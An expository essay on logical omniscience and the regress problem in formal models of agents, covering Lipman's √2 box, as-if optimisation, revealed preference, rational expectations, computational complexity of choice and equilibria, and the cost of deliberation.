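# Logical omniscience and the regress problem in formal models of agents

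## What does it mean for an agent to be logically omniscient?

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. No person is logically omniscient. Someone can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference, for example, without knowing the theorems that follow from them. Yet the standard formal models of choice in economics, statistics and philosophy treat agents as logically omniscient, often implicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry lists logical omniscience among the assumptions of most formal models of judgement and decision making, and describes it as psychologically unrealistic and technically hard to avoid. Attempts to avoid it also run into the regress problem, because an agent that has to reason about its choices must also decide how much to reason, and that decision itself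 requires reasoning.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named the problem in 1975, but the mistake behind it was already known. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, quotes Alan Turing on the view that machines can never surprise anyone. Turing attributed this view to the fallacy of assuming that as soon as a mind learns a fact, it also knows all the consequences of that fact. He added that this assumption is often useful, but that people easily forget it is false.

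### The box on the blackboard

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, illustrates the assumption of logical omniscience with a choice between $100 and a closed box. The box holds f(1) dollars, where f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. So the box is empty if that digit is 1 and holds $200 if it isn't. The experimenter writes the definition of f on a blackboard that the agent can read, so the agent knows the function. Lipman stipulates that f(1) is 200. On the usual economic analysis, a rational agent then takes the box because there is $200 in it. A real person could read the definition and still not know what the box contains.

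Seeing where the prediction comes from takes a little decision theory. A *state* is a description of everything that matters to the outcome and that the agent does not control. An *act* is an option, written as a function that gives a consequence for each state. The agent assigns a probability to each state and a number, a utility, to each consequence. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard theory has the agent choose the act for which this average is highest. Laid out this way, the choice looks like ordinary gambling:

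| Act | State: the digit is 1 | State: the digit is not 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the money | $100 | $100 |
| Take the box | $0 | $200 |

If the agent cares only about average dollars and thinks all ten digits equally likely, it values the box at 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 200, or $180, and takes it. The omniscient agent also takes the box at Lipman's amounts, so an observer could not tell the two apart. If the sure sum were $190, the omniscient agent would still take the box, but the ignorant one would take the money.

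The two agents would also pay different amounts for a calculator. With $100 on offer, an ignorant agent who could learn the digit before choosing would take the $100 in the one case in ten where the box is empty. This would raise its average payoff from $180 to $190, so it would pay up to $10 to learn the digit. The omniscient agent would pay nothing because it already knows the digit.

### Why consistent states force omniscience

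The standard theory does not permit one of the columns in the table. On the usual reading, a state is a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. It settles every relevant statement as true or false, and it contains no contradiction. Lipman locates the omniscience assumption in the requirement that states be consistent.

We say that the agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every state, and so has probability 1. The agent knows the axioms of arithmetic and the rules of inference, so these hold in every state. A state in which a theorem was false would be inconsistent, because it would contain the axioms, the rules, and the denial of something they imply. The theory excludes inconsistent states, so every theorem is true in every state, and the agent knows every theorem.

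Given Lipman's stipulation, "the 10,000th digit of √2 is not 1" is such a theorem. The column headed "the digit is 1" describes no consistent state, so it drops out. The box then pays $200 in every remaining state, so in the model it is the same act as a cheque for $200. Changing the agent's probabilities cannot represent doubt about the digit, because there is no state left in which the digit is 1.

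A logically omniscient agent can still be ignorant of nearly everything, including the weather and the other players' cards, but not of what follows from the things it does know. If it rains today, a state without rain is wrong about the world but consistent, so an agent that has not looked outside can give it any probability. But there is no consistent state in which multiplication works as usual and 200 times 1 is not 200.

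Rewording an option in logically equivalent terms also never changes the agent's choice, because logically equivalent statements are true in exactly the same states and so have the same probability. A model without omniscience can represent at least some of the cases in which people choose differently when the description changes. Hintikka saw that anyone who models knowledge with states must either accept omniscience or admit some logically inconsistent states, known as impossible worlds.

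If states need only be consistent with the axioms, a mathematical truth that the axioms do not imply could hold in some states and fail in others, leaving the agent unsure of it. Gödel showed that any workable list of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths of this kind. Many philosophers avoid this result by requiring every mathematical truth to hold in every state, since they take such truths to be necessary. The agent is certain of the digit of √2 under either requirement, because a finite calculation settles it.

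### Savage's challenge and Hacking's three cases

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms gave the standard theory its usual form, raised the difficulty in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing that digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox". He was inclined to think it would, but said he could not prove it.

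This is awkward for the most natural defence of omniscience, which is that it is an idealisation, like a plane without friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* article describes this defence, in which real agents are judged by how close they come to an ideal agent with no limits of memory or computation. On this view, a person who checks more beliefs for consistency is a better reasoner than one who checks fewer, although nobody can check them all. But in Savage's example, a bettor who spends $50 worth of labour to win a $10 bet comes closer to the ideal than one who guesses, and ends up poorer. The standard can therefore be bad advice as well as an inaccurate description. Savage also worried that nobody could add the cost of thinking back into this model, whereas physicists know how to add friction back into theirs.

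In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) answered Savage by loosening the betting theory and distinguished three kinds of case. Describing these cases requires two terms from the theory of computation. An *algorithm* is a finite list of mechanical steps for producing an answer, and a function is *computable* if some algorithm gives its value for every input.

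Mathematicians have an algorithm for finding any digit of π, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation it takes. For other questions nobody knows an algorithm, so the agent would have to invent one, with little idea beforehand of what that would take. For some questions no algorithm is possible, and Aaronson recounts the classic example. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can even sort statements into those a given formal system proves, disproves, or leaves undecided. An agent that knew all the consequences of the system's axioms would know everything the system proves, so it could do this sorting, which no machine could do even with unlimited time.

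Strictly, "no algorithm is possible" applies to a family of questions. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, but the agent cannot tell which.

Cases of the first kind vary enormously in difficulty. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n², steps. They generally call such algorithms efficient, and call those whose steps grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ, inefficient. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for finding the prime factors of a product takes, by Aaronson's estimate, roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps.

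Even if a problem is computable, solving it may take too long to be practical. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Unlike Hilbert's problem, this one is computable, since a machine could check all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols. But if n were 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the machine finished this search.

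Asking whether a much faster method exists is essentially asking whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, but nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they can't.

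Lipman's digit is at the easy end of this scale, and an ordinary laptop finds it in well under a second. The omniscience assumption is still unrealistic, because the experimenter can write a harder question on the board, such as whether a set of everyday beliefs is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example that fully checking only 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The article attributes this to the number of pairs of beliefs, which must be a mistake, because 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The 43-digit number it gives matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark 140 beliefs true or false.

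### Being informed, drawing consequences and choosing well

"Perfect rationality" usually means more than omniscience. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) identifies several assumptions behind the economist's "rational man": a clear picture of the options, a complete ranking of them, an unlimited ability to calculate without mistakes, and indifference to logically equivalent descriptions. Here it is enough to distinguish correct information, knowledge of all consequences, and choice of the best option. Small changes to the box example show how these differ.

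A logically omniscient agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but those beliefs can still be false. Suppose the experimenter made a copying error and filled the box according to the digits of √3. The agent will reason flawlessly from what the board says and may still end up with an empty box.

Or suppose the agent knows that the box holds $200 but takes the $100 out of habit. Its information is correct and it has missed none of the consequences, but it has failed to choose what it regards as best.

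The agent that matters for the omniscience problem reads an accurate board and always takes the option that looks best to it, but it still does not know the digit.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that a modeller should always assume that agents choose what they perceive as best, and should put every limit on rationality into the perceptions, which may be "totally inaccurate". His reason is that only whim could explain an agent who sees one option as best but takes another, and no model can hope to predict whim. This seems too hasty, because a habit can also override someone's judgement, and habits can be very regular. Rubinstein instead reserves the term "bounded rationality" for models that specify the procedure by which the agent decides. Still, a real advantage of Lipman's approach is that it lets a modeller describe someone who chooses badly because the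 calculations are hard, without also calling that person perverse or misinformed.

### The optimal action as a consequence

If an agent has to work out which action is optimal, then saying that it takes the optimal action is a claim that it knows the consequences of what it knows, as well as that it chooses well. Suppose the agent knows which options are available, knows its own preferences, and knows that an option is optimal if no available option is better. The optimal option follows from these three pieces of knowledge by logic and arithmetic, but the agent can have all three without knowing the answer, just as a student can know the axioms without knowing the theorem. Lipman observes that the familiar complaint that real people cannot compute the optimal action is precisely the statement that they are not logically omniscient.

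Assuming logical omniscience is harmless when an agent can see that it is choosing between $100 and $200, but the assumption becomes demanding as the problem grows. Rubinstein points out that the formula for maximizing a utility function is misleadingly simple, because the operation may be very complex.

One real case is the textbook theory of the consumer, in which a shopper faces prices and buys the best basket that the budget allows. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, point out that this problem is NP-hard when goods are indivisible, and they think it unlikely that a human could solve it optimally. With fifty goods, each of which the shopper either buys or leaves, there are about 10¹⁵ possible baskets, and inspecting one per second would take some 36 million years. There may be shortcuts for a particular shopping list, since NP-hardness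 concerns the worst cases, but nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that households may instead copy one another or adopt rules of thumb that produce mental accounting, where people treat money set aside for one purpose as separate from the rest. However, *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* offers a proof that behaving like a rational consumer can be easier than solving the optimisation problem that defines one.

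One problem with assuming that the agent already has the optimal action is that the modeller attributes their own solution to the agent. An economist may spend a week and a lot of computer time finding the best basket, then predict that the shopper will buy it. If the shopper buys something else only because they never did the calculation, the economist may look for unusual tastes or missing information to explain the choice.

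The other problem starts with the obvious repair, which is to charge the agent for thinking. Suppose the agent in front of the blackboard has a third option, which is to compute the digit for a fee before choosing. Since the digit is worth up to $10 to an agent who thinks all digits equally likely, computing it is worthwhile for $4 but not for $15. But reaching that verdict took another calculation, which needed a probability for the digit, the fee, and a list of the ways the agent might compute. Lipman reports that many people object to this repair because it assumes the agent can solve a harder problem than the one it supposedly could not solve. In 1991, Lipman had asked why an agent that picks its actions imperfectly because doing better is costly would not also pick its methods of deciding imperfectly. The modeller can add the cost of choosing a method, but then the same question comes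 up about choosing how to choose the method.

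## Does "as if" keep the modeller's computation out of the agent?

Economists have an older reply to the complaint that nobody could do the calculations in their models, and it doesn't penalise the agent for thinking. They say that the calculations are the economist's. "The shopper maximises utility" is then a claim about what the shopper buys, and it can be true even if the shopper does no mathematics, just as a planet stays in orbit without doing any. Whether this reply works depends on what "maximises" means, and economists use the word in at least four ways.

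| Reading of "the shopper maximises" | What it claims | Who or what has to find the best basket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of thinking | The shopper compares the baskets and picks the best | The shopper |
| Prediction of behaviour | The shopper buys the basket that the modeller calculates to be best | The modeller, and whatever produces the shopper's behaviour |
| Standard for judging | A shopper who buys another basket has fallen short | The judge |
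| Outcome of selection or learning | Shoppers arrive at the best basket after enough trial and error | The process of trial and error |

Only the description of thinking openly credits the shopper with the modeller's ability. Mongin (2000) observes in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that economists often start with this description, treating optimisation as a principle for the agent to apply, but retreat when someone points out how much work that would be. They then treat it as a principle for the theorist, who can describe any act that seems rational as optimising. This retreat leads to *as-if optimisation*, the claim that an agent behaves as though it had solved an optimisation problem, however its behaviour actually comes about.

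### The billiard player and the feather

The best-known defence of as-if optimisation is in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on the methodology of economics. Friedman suggested that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle by eye and calculates at lightning speed. Nobody believes that players do this, but Friedman trusted the method because anyone who could not reach essentially the same result in some other way would not be an expert. He thought it a short step from there to saying that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and had worked out the most profitable output.

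One of Friedman's own examples is less permissive than the common reading of his essay, that it never matters whether an assumption is realistic. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman’s F53*, argues that none of the usual readings fits everything Friedman wrote. In the example, a compact ball dropped from a roof falls as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather does not. Friedman held that anyone who uses the vacuum formula must also specify where it works, and that this specification is an essential part of the hypothesis. So an economist who says that shoppers behave as if they maximise must also say which shopping problems the claim applies to.

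Some problems are clearly like the ball. Rubinstein gives the example of a consumer who always spends a fixed fraction of the budget on one good and the rest on another. Suppose the fraction is 30%, the budget is $100, and the goods cost $2 and $5 a unit. The consumer spends $30 on the first good and $70 on the second, which buys 15 units of the first and 14 of the second. An economist who uses calculus to maximise the utility function x^0.3 × y^0.7 within the same budget, where x and y are the two quantities, gets the same answer, and would at any other prices too. The consumer's rule takes only a few seconds to apply. However, the two answers can differ if the goods are sold only in whole units.

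### What selection can find

Friedman's remark about experts relies on selection, since people who play billiards badly do not become experts. He also described the leaves on a tree, which are positioned as if each had worked out where it would get the most sunlight. Leaves do not calculate, but they grow better where there is more sun. The economist Armen Alchian had applied similar reasoning to firms in 1950. Firms that behave too unprofitably go out of business, so the survivors may look as if they maximise profit even if none of them tried to.

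This would move the computation out of the agent and into a process that nobody carries out on purpose. Economists who rely on the argument should therefore study that process, but most have not. *Towards a Not Too Rational Macroeconomics* (1993) names Jack Hirshleifer, Richard Day, and Nelson and Winter as Alchian's true successors. It criticizes standard theory for instead assuming rationality in order to explain behaviour from the external situation alone.

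Competition also has limits as a way of finding the best choice. If a million shops were each choosing which of fifty products to stock, and each tried a combination every day that no shop had tried before, they would need about three million years to try them all. Real competition is more efficient because shops copy successful rivals and then make small changes, but these changes can lead to a combination that no further small change improves, even though a better one exists.

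A firm also competes only against its actual rivals, which may not include the best possible firm. Working out what to do costs the firm money, so, like Savage's bettor, it can end up poorer for having found the right answer. Selection favours methods that do well after their costs are subtracted, so it gives little reason to expect firms to follow the plan that a modeller with free computing time would find.

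### What a representation theorem claims

A more modest version of "as if" needs no story about selection. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, explain it through representation theorems. A *representation theorem* shows that an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, if and only if some utility function of a given type predicts them. Savage proved such a theorem for expected utility. Anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms behaves as if she had probabilities in mind and used them to calculate expected utilities. Dekel and Lipman say that because the theory's predictions are about choices, choices that violate the axioms can refute it, but the fact that people rarely make these calculations cannot.

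A simpler theorem shows how little we may learn about the agent from such a claim. Suppose that an agent who chooses an option from a long list also chooses it from any shorter list that is taken from the long one and includes that option. Rubinstein proves that such an agent chooses as if from a fixed ranking of the options. To find the ranking, the theorist puts one option above another if the agent picks it when only those two are available.

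An employer might read applications in alphabetical order and hire the first candidate who scores at least 70 on a test, or the last one on the list if nobody does. Herbert Simon called this kind of procedure *satisficing*. If Adams scores 72 and Baker scores 95, she hires Adams without looking at Baker. Her choices satisfy the condition, so the theorist can say that she maximises. But the ranking she is said to maximise places Adams above Baker, although Baker did far better on the employer's test. The theorist has not credited her with any calculation she didn't do, but has had to treat alphabetical order as a preference.

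Economists often want to claim more than this. If they claim that a firm maximises profit, they cannot redefine profit to fit whatever the firm did, because profit is measured in dollars. The claim is true only if the firm arrives at the choice that maximises profit.

Some simple procedures fail the test. Suppose the employer starts from A when the list is short and from Z when it is long, and that Adams, Baker and Clark all score above 70. If three names count as a long list, she hires Clark from the list of three but Adams from a list of just Adams and Clark. No single ranking of the candidates produces both choices. Rubinstein finds it hard to think of plausible procedures, other than satisficing, that satisfy the condition without maximising anything.

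Dekel and Lipman think the story behind a model matters, because an economist who finds it plausible has more reason to trust the model's predictions about situations nobody has yet observed. They imagine a black box that perfectly predicts an agent's choice from any set of options. Even this box would be hard to use. An economist designing the best auction, for example, would have to feed every possible auction into it, because she would not understand why the bidders choose as they do. Someone who gives up the story that people calculate therefore needs another reason to expect the predictions to hold under a new tax or new prices.

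Representation theorems also keep the assumption of logical omniscience, because it comes from allowing only consistent states, a restriction made before any axiom is stated. Lipman's box and a cheque for $200 are still the same act, so the theory cannot distinguish them even if an agent accepts the cheque but chooses $100 over the box. Lipman's 1999 theorem allows for this behaviour by admitting inconsistent states.

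### The comparison that only the theorist makes

Mongin has a simpler example of the theorist doing the agent's work. A candidate is considering three jobs. Job a is a senior post at $50,000 a year, job b is an intermediate post at $55,000, and job c is a junior post at $60,000. The candidate finds either job acceptable when offered a and b, or b and c. The candidate has never chosen between a and c, and may be unable to, because the gaps in prestige and pay are both large.

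The theorist now wants to know which jobs the candidate would accept if all three were on offer. The theory of *revealed preference* reads preferences off choices, so choosing a when b is available reveals that a is at least as good as b. Likewise, choosing b when c is available reveals that b is at least as good as c. The theorist infers that a is at least as good as c. Running the chain the other way gives c at least as good as a, so the two must tie. An axiom called *congruence* requires the agent's choices to respect such chains, so the only answer it permits is that all three jobs are acceptable.

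Mongin points out that the theorist made the comparison between a and c, and the candidate did nothing that corresponds to it. He accepts that a rational person's earlier choices commit that person to something, but he cannot see how they commit anyone to inferences that an observer draws from them. If there were a hundred options and only the 99 neighbouring pairs had been observed, the theorist would infer the other 4,851 comparisons.

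The inference can also be wrong. Mongin describes a bather who notices temperature differences only of three degrees or more. This bather is indifferent between baths at 17°C and 19°C, and between 19°C and 21°C. The theorist infers that the bather is also indifferent between 17°C and 21°C, but the bather can feel that difference and prefers one of the two baths.

Dekel and Lipman could accept all this without much trouble. For them the inferred tie is a prediction, and an experimenter can test it by offering the missing choice. Mongin's example does more damage to anyone who uses the axioms to say how a rational person must choose, because it presents the theorist's reasoning as an obligation of the agent. (His larger objection to optimisation is the regress of decision procedures.)

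### Farmers who already know the price

Macroeconomists build the theorist's work into the agent more directly. In 1961 John Muth proposed giving the people in a model the same expectations that the model itself implies, an assumption economists call *rational expectations*. It rules out people who make the same avoidable forecasting mistake year after year.

Suppose that farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, and that a larger harvest brings the price down. Let the price be 120 minus the price they expected. If they expect 40, for example, the price turns out to be 80. Only an expectation of 60 comes true. The economist finds 60 by solving x = 120 − x, and the rational expectations model assumes that the farmers expect 60 from the start.

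That equation is easy to solve, but many current models are not. In these models, households differ in wealth and shocks hit the whole economy. Prices then depend on how wealth is spread across households, so each household has to forecast how that whole distribution will change. Solving these models still takes professional economists a very large amount of computation, but every household in them behaves as if it had the solution. In 1998 Krusell and Smith made the problem manageable by letting households forecast prices from a few summary statistics, such as average wealth. Some economists regard this as a numerical shortcut, but one can also read it as a claim that households themselves simplify.

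The economist Thomas Sargent made the general complaint in *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* (1993) that agents in these models know much more than the econometrician who studies them. The econometrician has to use limited data to estimate the probabilities that govern the economy, while the agents have "somehow solved" these problems of estimation and inference before the model begins.

Sargent replied by making the agents more like econometricians. They form theories, estimate them from data, and revise them as more data arrive, and the researcher checks whether they end up with rational expectations. For example, suppose the wheat farmers first expect a price of 40, and afterwards expect the average of all past prices. The first price is 80, so they expect 80 and the next price is 40. The average is now 60, which is the economist's solution, and the farmers have reached it without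 writing down an equation. They expect 60 and get it every year from then on.

If the farmers instead expect last year's price to repeat, the price alternates between 80 and 40 forever. So whether learning supports the as-if claim depends on how people learn. In 1989, Albert Marcet and Sargent studied the conditions under which agents who fit their forecasts to past data by least squares converge to rational expectations. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent put artificial agents into a model economy with five types of household and five goods. The agents found a set of trading strategies by trial and error, and the researchers could then verify that it was an equilibrium.

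Sargent acknowledged the limits of this programme. Theories of equilibrium are most likely to work in situations that people have often experienced. People in Eastern Europe after 1989 faced new rules and unfamiliar opportunities, and had no long series of past prices to average. The researcher also has to choose, from many plausible options, what the artificial agents know at the outset and how they learn. Sargent found it ironic that economists have to be smarter when they make their agents less rational, because the models become larger and harder to analyse. QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* also discusses his observation that econometricians did not rush to adopt models whose agents imitate them. Sargent thought this might be because these models add parameters, and econometricians want fewer.

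### Testing "as if" with hard problems

Learning and selection may spare an individual agent a calculation, but they cannot make a hard problem easy. Suppose shoppers reliably bought the best basket of indivisible goods, whatever the prices and budget. Anyone with an NP-hard problem could then translate it into a list of prices and read the solution off the shoppers' receipts. If they always shopped promptly, this would be an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems, whether the shoppers used arithmetic, habit or imitation. Complexity results apply to any process that an ordinary computer could simulate efficiently.

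The argument depends on the condition "whatever the prices and budget". A shopper who faces the same prices every week may have found the best basket by chance years ago and kept buying it. An observer who has seen only a few purchases has even less reason to infer that the shopper did much computation.

The *knapsack problem* shows why this kind of choice is hard. A hiker who can carry at most 10 kilograms wants to pack the most valuable load from four items that cannot be divided.

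| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 kg | $66 | $11.00 |
| B | 5 kg | $50 | $10.00 |
| C | 5 kg | $49 | $9.80 |
| D | 4 kg | $28 | $7.00 |

A sensible rule is to pack the item with the highest value per kilogram, then the next highest that still fits, and so on. The hiker packs A, has no room for B or C, and adds D, for a total of $94. The best load is B and C, worth $99. Trial and error with small changes will not get the hiker from the first load to the best one, because both items have to change at once. Replacing A with B lowers the value to $78, and replacing D with B makes the load too heavy.

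The best load also changes abruptly with the limit. At 9 kilograms it is B and D, at 10 it is B and C, and at 11 it is A and B. Four items give only 16 combinations to check, but each additional item doubles that number.

Murawski and Bossaerts tested people on knapsack problems in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016). Participants saw a set of items with values and weights and tried to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. They did worse on problems that are harder by the standards of computer science, and only a minority found the best selection. Those who found it often did so quickly, but seemed not to realise that they had. A hiker who tries B and C can likewise see that they are worth $99, but can't tell from that alone whether another load is worth more. Participants also kept working after further effort was no longer worthwhile, so a model that accounts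 for the effort of thinking and assumes that people stop at the right moment would not describe them well either.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the knapsack problems that people meet may still be easy. If the weights are whole numbers of kilograms and the limit is 100, a computer can fill in a table of the best value for each limit from 1 to 100, adding one item at a time. With fifty items, the table has 5,000 entries. The method becomes slow when the weights and the limit have many digits, but few hikers weigh their gear that precisely.

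An agent may also be satisfied with nearly the best load. By rounding the values and building a similar table, a computer can find a load worth at least 99% of the maximum. For fifty items the table has roughly 12.5 million entries, which a laptop can handle easily. For some other NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a crowd who all know one another, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P equals NP. But for the knapsack problem, hardness does not refute the claim that people do almost as well as a maximiser.

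It does threaten a claim that economists often care about more, that assuming maximisation predicts which items people choose. The hiker's $94 load is within about 5% of the best load's value, but the two loads have no items in common. Assuming maximisation would therefore give a nearly correct prediction of the value of what people carry, but a completely wrong prediction of sales of item A.

Risky choices with many parts raise a similar difficulty. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2022) studied an expected-utility maximiser whose choices must all be computable in polynomial time. He proved, on standard conjectures about hardness, that she must behave as if she bracketed her choices, splitting a large decision into parts and settling them separately. If what she cares about depends on more complicated combinations of the parts, she can't maximise it in every case. Camara also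 proved that such a person can sometimes better satisfy her own preferences with rules of thumb that violate the axioms of expected utility. An observer who judged her by those axioms would then fault her for using a method that serves her better.

### Equilibria that nobody can find

When several agents choose at once, an economist usually predicts a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof does not give an efficient way to find one.

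Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to high precision is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. A typical problem in this class involves an enormous network in which each point has at most one arrow in and one out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. A path with a known start must end somewhere, but finding an end by following the arrows could take exponentially many steps. Chen and Deng extended the result to games with only two players.

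Nobody has proved that PPAD problems can't be solved efficiently, and most theorists doubt that they are as hard as NP-hard problems, because a solution always exists. But if they can't be solved efficiently, no realistic learning process can bring players to equilibrium quickly in every game. Some games, such as the wheat farmers' market, are still easy. Approximation also helps, though less than with the knapsack. For two players with n options and a fixed margin of error, the number of steps in the fastest known general methods grows like n to the power of log n, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

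In a game that never ends, the best reply may be impossible to compute. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players cooperates or defects. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Knoblauch proved in 1994 that when this game repeats forever, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. Nachbar and Zame proved a similar result in 1996 for players who give less weight to later rounds.

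Such an opponent is fairly simple to build if players care about their long-run average payoff. The opponent uses a numbered list of all possible computer programs. It cooperates as long as the agent does, but sets a test in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the nth test, the agent's move counts as a guess about program n. If that program eventually stops and prints "cooperate" or "defect", the agent's move must match. If it never stops, or prints something else, either move is fine. The opponent runs more and more of the programs in the background, and defects forever once it finds a wrong guess or an unprovoked defection in an ordinary round.

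Some sequence of moves passes every test, and the tests become so rare that they do not affect the average. So a best reply exists, and it earns the payoff from lasting cooperation. But suppose a computer program chooses the agent's moves. Someone can write another program that simulates the match up to the test about itself and prints the opposite of the agent's move there. The agent fails that test, and the opponent eventually finds out. This happens to every program the agent could use, so no computable process of learning or selection could produce the best reply. Rubinstein mentions Michael Rabin's related 1957 result that one player in a win-lose game can have a winning strategy but no computable one.

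These opponents are contrived, and the punishment may come only after more rounds than anyone will ever play. Even so, the results mean that economists can't assume without argument that each player responds to the others as if optimally. Economists have to restrict the opponents or the length of the game, or accept something less than the best reply.

### Predicting the result without the moves

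So far the modeller has found the best choice and the agent may have missed it. A novice watching a chess master is in the opposite position, confident that the master will beat an ordinary club player but unable to predict the master's next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the same situation with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People could predict the consequences of Deep Blue's moves better than the moves themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives the narrator to the airport, and the narrator can't predict the individual turns but is sure where the trip will end.

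In *Vingean agency*, Demski uses the title phrase to mean agency as it appears to someone who knows less than the agent. The phrase refers to Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting agents smarter than oneself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't work out her plan, so he reasons from her goals and expects her plan to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If Bob later learns enough to calculate exactly what Alice will do, he no longer needs to think about her goals, and in this sense her agency disappears for him.

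Demski contrasts this with the viewpoint of representation theorems. Savage's theorist knows all the agent's choices, including hypothetical ones it will never face, and constructs beliefs and preferences to fit them. This viewpoint does not show why the agent's goals were useful to Bob. One reader replied that this is not a flaw in the notion of agency, because someone who can compute all the underlying details does not need any abstraction. The density of helium explains why a balloon rises, even though one could in principle add up the forces from all the molecules. Demski answered that the problem is with expected utility theory, which does not connect agency to other notions of optimisation that should be closely related to it.

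The novice's prediction requires only that the master play better than the opponent, not optimally. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody can say in general which moves are optimal. The novice's use of "the agent maximises" is therefore much safer than the economist's, but it predicts only the winner, not the moves. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect bread sales needs to predict what agents will choose, which is like predicting the moves.

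Bob can sometimes recover part of what is missing by watching Alice. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. He has then used her computation to learn something about the world without doing the computation himself.

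## Why does charging for thought lead to a regress?

As-if optimisation leaves thinking out of the model of the agent. The obvious alternative is to include it and charge for it. The economist Frank Knight suggested something like this in 1921, in a footnote about a boy picking berries who has to decide when to stop. The boy does not draw curves of utility and effort, and Knight thought he was right not to. If deliberation costs more than it is worth, he wrote, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, finds this almost incoherent, since whatever it is rational to do can't really be irrational. The paradox goes away if the boy chooses among decision procedures instead of actions, and includes the cost of thinking when he compares them. "Stop when the basket feels heavy" can then be a better choice than "draw the curves", even if the curves would give a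 slightly better stopping point.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes this repair as a subtraction. Let U(p) be how well the agent does on average when it follows procedure p, and let C(p) be the average cost of running p. The overall value of the procedure is then

V(p) = U(p) − C(p),

and the best procedure is the one with the highest V. Computer scientists have developed a formal theory of the value of computation from the same subtraction.

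The idea of charging for thought is older than the notation for it. The statistician I. J. Good raised the problem of betting on a remote digit of π in 1950, well before Savage. He later distinguished Type I rationality, which is maximising expected utility, from Type II rationality, which is maximising it after allowing for the cost of thinking. William Baumol and Richard Quandt gave economists the phrase "optimally imperfect decisions" in 1964. In their account, a firm refines its calculations until the next refinement would cost as much as it would bring in, then acts on a decision it knows is imperfect.

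An agent with Type II rationality treats thinking as one of its options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats "calculate" this way. Calculating can lead to the same outcomes as acting directly, but each is made worse by the effort of calculating. A logically omniscient agent would never choose to calculate, so this approach requires an agent that can be unsure of mathematical facts.

In Lipman's example, the box is worth $180 to an agent that believes it has a 0.1 probability of being empty. Computing the digit first would add $10, minus the cost of the computation. But suppose the agent doesn't know how hard the computation is, and thinks it is equally likely to cost $2 or $30. The agent could pay $1 for an estimate that reveals the true cost.

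| Procedure | Average payoff after costs |
| --- | --- |
| Take the box at once | $180 |
| Compute the digit whatever it costs, then choose | $190 − $16 = $174 |
| Pay $1 for the estimate, and compute only if the cost is $2 | $183 |

Computing without the estimate is not worthwhile, because it costs $16 on average. With the estimate, the agent computes only in the half of cases where computing costs $2, and it ends up with an average of $188 in those cases. In the other half it takes the box, worth $180. The overall average is $184, or $183 after paying for the estimate, which is $3 better than taking the box at once.

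Another procedure needs no estimate. If the agent pays for the computation as it goes, it can start computing and give up if it has not finished after spending $2, since the remaining $28 would buy an improvement of only $10. It then ends up with $188 half the time and $178 the other half, which again averages $183. But the agent can use this procedure only if it has thought of giving up, and coming up with procedures takes thought too.

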